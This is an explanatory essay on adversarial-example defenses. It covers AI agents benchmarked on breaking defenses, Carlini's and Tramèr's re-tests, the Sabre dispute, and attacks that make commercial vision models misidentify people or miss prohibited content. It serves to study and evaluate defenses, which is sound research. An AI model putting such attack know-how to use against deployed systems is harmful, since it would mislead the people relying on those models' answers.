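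Each agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 images and has to return altered images within the usual L∞ bound. The benchmark counts a defense as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on clean images. Some defenses may be too robust to break by this standard, so even a perfect attacker might score less than 100%. For example, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's survey kept 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, down from 89.7% on clean images.

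The earlier version also shows where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model on real defenses, broke 11 of the 51. Its 40 failures happened at these stages:

| Stage | Failures |
|---|---|
| Getting the defense to run as a single function | 20 |
| Computing gradients through it | 9 |
| Making a one-step attack work | 9 |
| Extending it to many steps | 2 |

In 29 of the 40 failures, the agent therefore never had a usable gradient, and many of these failures came from ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

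The remaining failures were more like the mistakes human testers had made. In one case, the agent replaced a step that blocked the gradient with an invented gradient based on the sum of the pixels, which was useless for an attack. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found a correct fix. Giving it the paper that described how to break the defense did not help much.

Carlini and colleagues caution that some of their copies were simplified or used poor settings, so an agent's success does not prove that the original defense is broken.

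Nobody seems to have published an AutoAdvExBench score for a model released in 2026, so the 37% comes from 2025 agents. Newer agents would probably do better, if only because they handle unfamiliar code more reliably. It is less clear whether they can also recognize and repair a misleading gradient.

Recent work on language models gives mixed evidence about how much of an expert's job a program can do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human experts still regularly succeed in attacking language models and their defenses where automated attacks fail. But in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and improved attack algorithms on their own, and the resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for a new defense, the role Croce and Hein gave to a fixed set of attacks.

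## Why weak evaluations kept passing

By 2020, designers of defenses had plenty of advice on how to test them. Carlini and Wagner published recommendations in 2017, Athalye and colleagues listed signs of masked gradients in 2018, and detailed guidelines followed in 2019. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably". He and his co-authors then broke all thirteen defenses they had picked, and he ended the essay by admitting he had no answer.

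### What changed between 2017 and 2020

Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many papers each year included an adaptive attack, but their estimates don't match the papers' contents well. The table therefore adds a minimum count of papers in which researchers built an attack tailored to their own defense.

| | 2017 re-test | 2018 re-test | 2020 re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses covered | 10, from 7 papers | 9 | 13 |
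| Papers with an adaptive attack, as estimated in 2020 | close to zero | one third | nearly all |
| Papers with an attack built for the defense, minimum count | 2 of 7 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 13 |
| Defenses with code available | 3 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 13 of 13 |
| Defenses bypassed at least partly | 10 | 7 | 13 |

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues and Hendrycks and Gimpel both tried to evade their own detectors, so "close to zero" is too low for that year. The 2018 papers on thermometer encoding, local intrinsic dimensionality, random resizing and Defense-GAN each included an attack tailored to its own defense. Athalye and colleagues write that all nine ICLR papers argued for robustness to adaptive attacks, but a paper can argue for that without testing it properly.

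The 2020 accounts are inconsistent about how many of the thirteen defense papers attempted an adaptive evaluation. In the abstract of their 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues say all thirteen did, but in the chapters on the sparse Fourier transform, the Max-Mahalanobis loss and EMPIR, they write that the original papers contain no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks. Carlini also counts three papers without an adaptive evaluation, but a paragraph later he writes that "all of these papers" tried. The best reading is that ten of the thirteen (77%) attempted one.

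Even the count of ten may be too high. The study describes designers building an attack specifically for their own defense in only six cases: The Odds are Odd, the speech detector, Mixup Inference, ME-Net, asymmetrical adversarial training, and Turning a Weakness into a Strength. For the other four, it mentions only standard attacks and transfer attacks, though it may not list everything the designers tried.

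By this stricter count, the share rose from 29% to 44% and then to 46%, a much smaller improvement than a rise from almost none to almost all. The samples are small, and deciding what counts as adaptive is partly a matter of judgment. If a defense is a single differentiable network, ordinary PGD on the whole network may be sufficient to test it.

Code became much easier to get, although the counts are not quite comparable. The 2018 figure covers only complete source code available at the time, while the 2020 figure includes code that designers supplied on request. The code often exposed a defense's fault, but some designers, including those of the speech detector, did not share the program they had used for their own attack.

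### Better tests, same outcome

Carlini judged that the 2020 defenses had failed in basically the same way as earlier ones, often by making gradient descent difficult. He was most worried that the papers argued at length that their defenses did not do this, when in his view all of them did.

Masked gradients do not seem to explain every failure that Tramèr and colleagues studied. They saw no sign of masked gradients in asymmetrical adversarial training, and they broke the diverse ensemble mainly by running ordinary attacks for longer. They also consider inconsistent loss functions a deeper problem than losses that are hard to optimize.

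Better testing can also do little to reduce the share of published defenses that are broken. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, only two of which work, and publish every idea that passes their own tests. If the tests catch 80% of the failures, the researchers publish about 20 broken defenses and two working ones, so 91% of the published defenses are broken. If the tests catch 90%, about ten broken defenses are published, and the share is still 83%. Nobody seems to have counted how many ideas researchers tested and dropped, so the size of this effect is unknown.

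Carlini offered three other explanations: evaluation is hard, expert reviewers are scarce, and authors gain nothing by breaking their own work.

### Evaluation is hard

Researchers trained in machine learning usually try to make a method work, and Carlini thought it was hard for them to think like someone trying to break it. The best evidence comes from careful papers such as ME-Net's, whose designers tested the defense thoroughly but did not average gradients over its random choices. Experienced attackers also made mistakes. The 2018 study, for example, attacked a faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning.

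Other failures were easier to avoid, such as testing the diverse ensemble with attacks of only ten steps.

An expert can also work quickly. *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) is a recording of Carlini's terminal as he broke a defense due to appear at CCS, a leading security conference. The session lasted about two and a half hours. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, he said that he no longer needed new science for such work. He compared the new defense with a long list of those he had already broken and looked for a matching pattern. A designer without that list might need far longer to find the same fault.

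By 2022, Carlini doubted that difficulty alone explained the weak evaluations. In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, he compared the field with symmetric encryption, where researchers had reached a nearly perfect standard. He said that researchers now knew how to evaluate a defense correctly if they tried hard, yet the field kept publishing defenses that undergraduates could break.

Measuring a model's robustness to within a few percentage points is difficult even for specialists, but noticing that an attack took only ten steps, or that a reported accuracy is impossible, takes much less skill. The difficulty of measuring robustness explains what happened to ME-Net much better than it explains the ensemble's ten-step attacks.

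### Too few expert reviewers

According to Carlini, the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received 50 to 100 papers proposing defenses. With so many submissions, a few were likely to have only reviewers who had never evaluated a defense, and some of those papers would be accepted by luck.

Some flawed defenses can get through even when reviewers catch most of them. Suppose a conference receives 75 flawed defenses, and each has a 95% chance of being assigned a reviewer who spots the flaw. On average, almost four still get through, and the chance that the conference rejects all 75 is about 2%.

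The 2020 study selected only defenses accepted at these conferences, so all thirteen had passed peer review. At least one of the papers contained evidence that its evaluation was weak. The error-correcting defense reported nearly 40% accuracy at a bound that lets an attacker turn every image grey, yet the summary review at NeurIPS called its results "very promising".

This evidence covers only papers that passed peer review. Carlini notes that many other defenses with obvious flaws appear online and never get into a conference, so peer review stops some of them. These studies don't show what share it stops.

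There is also some evidence that few people were attacking defenses. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini said that papers he had co-authored had probably broken more defenses for image classifiers than all other papers combined. He attributed this mostly to enjoying the work and getting to new defenses before anyone else. This share may therefore reflect who chose to attack defenses more than who was able to. In 2024, Carlini wrote that hundreds of people, if not thousands, could do it.

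### Nothing to gain from a break

In Carlini's view, an author who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. A strong attack took time, reviewers did not require one, and if it succeeded, the author was left with a negative result. Carlini did not accuse anyone of making a test weak on purpose.

Of these causes, designers' bias toward their own defenses has the least direct evidence. The mistakes almost always made a defense look better than it was, which would happen whether they came from bias or inexperience. Telling the two apart would require comparing how hard designers worked on their defenses with how hard they worked on their attacks, and none of the re-tests did this.

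Carlini also blamed reviewers for rewarding excessive claims. As far as he could tell, the only way to get a defense accepted was to claim that it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. Reviewers rejected good papers with narrower claims, and he wanted conferences to start accepting them.

Papers with modest claims could still be accepted, at least at ICLR 2018. The conference accepted cascade adversarial training, despite its low reported accuracy under attack, and a defense that claimed robustness only to black-box attacks. However, two papers do not show how often reviewers rejected others like them.

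Researchers also had little incentive to re-test defenses, which may help explain why papers proposing defenses far outnumbered re-tests. A break that uses only known techniques may be hard to present as new research, however useful it is to people who might rely on the defense.

### Sabre, a defense from 2024

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) presented a defense that filters noise out of an input and reconstructs it before classification. It appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), one of the top conferences in computer security, a field whose researchers should be used to thinking like attackers.

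Carlini found two results in the paper that a reviewer should have questioned. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an L∞ bound of 0.5, where the grey-square attack limits any model to about 10%. It also reported a case in which the defended model's accuracy rose from 83% without an attack to 94% under attack.

Diallo and Patras replied that their defense removes noise from the input, which can make the model more accurate. Carlini answered that, in that case, an attacker would do better to leave the image alone, because the model's accuracy would be 83% without an attack and 94% under the attacks in the paper.

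Sabre's evaluation was weak because its code applied BPDA to the filtering step, which already had a useful gradient. When Carlini changed one line to remove BPDA, the model's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

What followed is known from Carlini's account of the exchange:

1. Diallo and Patras said that their first code release had been incomplete and published a new version. It contained an additional step, absent from the paper, that rounds values before classification.
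2. Carlini broke this version by changing one line again. Rounding does block gradients, and this time the evaluation had failed to use BPDA where it was needed.
3. The authors said that this fix was incomplete too and needed an adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks without receiving the code or a description of the change. He also asked the conference's program chairs for help, which led nowhere.
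4. In late May 2024, after he had published his criticism, they sent a third version with changes running to about 300 lines. He disabled one line, and the defense failed again.

The authors defended leaving the extra step out of the paper by saying that such details were not fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini accepted that research code can contain bugs, but he rejected this explanation. Sabre should have withstood the first attack without the step unless the step was necessary, in which case the paper should have described it.

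Sabre was not the only such paper at S&P. A defense accepted there in 2023 reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by 2.5, although pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a change of 1 is enough to turn any image into any other. The paper also claimed robustness to an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image, which on MNIST usually contains the entire digit.

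### Did the three causes persist?

The Sabre case only partly supports the claim that evaluation is hard. Its designers knew about BPDA but applied it incorrectly, using it where it did harm and leaving it out where it was needed. But anyone could have seen, without running an attack, that 60% accuracy at a bound of 0.5 was impossible.

The evidence for a failure of peer review is stronger. Carlini acknowledged that the reviewers were volunteers, but concluded that they either could not do the work properly or had too much of it. If hundreds of people could have spotted the problem, though, the field no longer lacked experts, and the conference had failed to assign the paper to one.

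He suggested this was because reviewers did not realize that a paper claiming a strong defense against adversarial examples deserved similar suspicion to one claiming to settle whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in theoretical computer science. Even a reviewer with no background in that field would be suspicious of the P versus NP paper and would ask for an expert.

The case is weaker evidence about incentives. Diallo and Patras repaired their defense after each break instead of withdrawing the claim, as the incentive argument predicts, but authors who sincerely believed in their method would do the same.

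The incentives for re-testing defenses had changed little. Carlini called his own attack too simple to be interesting and was surprised that dozens of people weren't racing to break defenses published at the most prestigious conferences. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who correctly broke the next defense at one of four security conferences before he did.

Two papers from one conference cannot show how common such failures still were. But the problem extended beyond image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same gap between original and later evaluations in twelve defenses for language models.

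### How far the samples reach

If Tramèr and colleagues had drawn their thirteen defenses at random, the failure of all thirteen would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of comparable defenses fail. At any lower failure rate, thirteen failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

Tramèr et al. (2020) chose each of the 13 defenses they attacked to illustrate an idea. They picked k-Winners-Take-All because it deliberately hides its gradients, which made it an obvious target. They picked the Max-Mahalanobis loss because it improved on an earlier defense and looked like a strong candidate, and the speech detector because it was the only defense they had seen at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS that did not deal with images. When two defenses seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they kept one, so a popular approach counted no more than a rare one. Because these choices could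 bias the sample either way, it is impossible to say whether it was weaker or stronger than the field.

The 2018 study gives a closer estimate of the failure rate because it covered every ICLR paper that met its criteria. Its attacks at least partly broke seven of the nine defenses, or 78%. That figure covers only one conference in one year, and adding two more defenses would change it noticeably.

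Croce and Hein's AutoAttack survey found less severe failures, with only 27% of the deterministic models losing more than ten points. The survey included many variants of adversarial training, which the 2020 study mostly left out. Its fixed set of attacks may also have missed some weaknesses. Both results can be true if unusual defenses tended to fail badly while variants of a sound method only somewhat overstated their robustness.

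The record may also be missing some re-tests that confirmed a defense. These make less striking papers than re-tests that break one, so researchers may have left some unpublished. The 2018 and 2020 re-tests avoid this problem because they include results for every defense selected.

Breaking a defense shows that a claim is false for one model, but someone might still build a better model from the same idea. Tramèr and colleagues say that they do not consider the techniques worthless and that some versions might improve robustness.

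Their own results show signs of this, since asymmetrical adversarial training and ME-Net's classifier both seemed to keep some real robustness. But they also report that most of the defenses brought not even a partial improvement over an undefended model. They say that anyone who wants to revive one of the ideas must show that it holds up against a strong adaptive attack.

### Does the threat model describe a real attacker?

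In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues raised an objection that applies even to a perfect evaluation. They argued that defense papers had mostly studied abstract games with no connection to a specific security problem. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and one who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, draw on it or choose another picture. A defense that holds only when no pixel changes by more than 8/255 of its range may not stop these attackers.

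Goodfellow, who helped invent the fast gradient sign method, co-wrote the paper. He and his co-authors did not oppose research on robustness, but they wanted each paper to state its attacker's goal and what the attacker can and cannot do.

Researchers who re-tested defenses conceded much of this. *Advice on performing adversarial example defense evaluations* (2018), a set of slides based on the ICLR study, gives two definitions of an adversarial example. It describes the first, any input that someone has made to fool a network, as correct but hard to formalize. It describes the second, a misclassified input within a fixed distance of an original, as incomplete but easy to formalize.

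The 2019 guidelines defended narrow limits on attacks by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser ones. But a model that withstands small changes may still fail against a cropped image.

Athalye and colleagues agreed that threat models should be realistic, but they were mainly concerned with restrictions on the attacker that make a defense look stronger. They thought a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training algorithm and query the network. It should not artificially limit the attacker's computation. They wrote that a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

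By 2022, Carlini shared part of the objection. He separated three reasons to study the subject: general robustness, robustness to the worst possible attack, and robustness to practical attacks. He questioned the standard setting, which allows only small changes to an input, by asking, "Who even is the adversary here?" He still saw a chance of progress on practical attacks and called for more attacks and defenses on systems that people use.

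Weak evaluations may also have lasted partly because the defenses faced no real adversary. A bank finds out that its fraud filter has failed because criminals exploit it. Nobody loses anything when a defense for CIFAR-10 fails, so the mistake stays in the literature until another researcher chooses to look for it.

Newer systems have given small changes a clearer practical use. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) accept that critics had reason to ask "so what?" about earlier work. They point out that people now ask AI models that can interpret images to check news photographs or compare products. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that it looks ordinary to the person, but the model interprets it as something else and answers confidently. Here the change has to be small, because the person would otherwise notice it.

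Zhang and colleagues attacked six commercial models with methods that researchers had known for years. The attacks made a model misidentify a person or miss prohibited content, with success rates between 22% and 100%. These results counter the claim that no real attacker needs small changes, but they do not justify every detail of the standard test, because the attacks transferred from public models to commercial ones whose weights the attackers could not see, whereas most of the broken defenses had claimed to withstand an attacker who knew everything about them.
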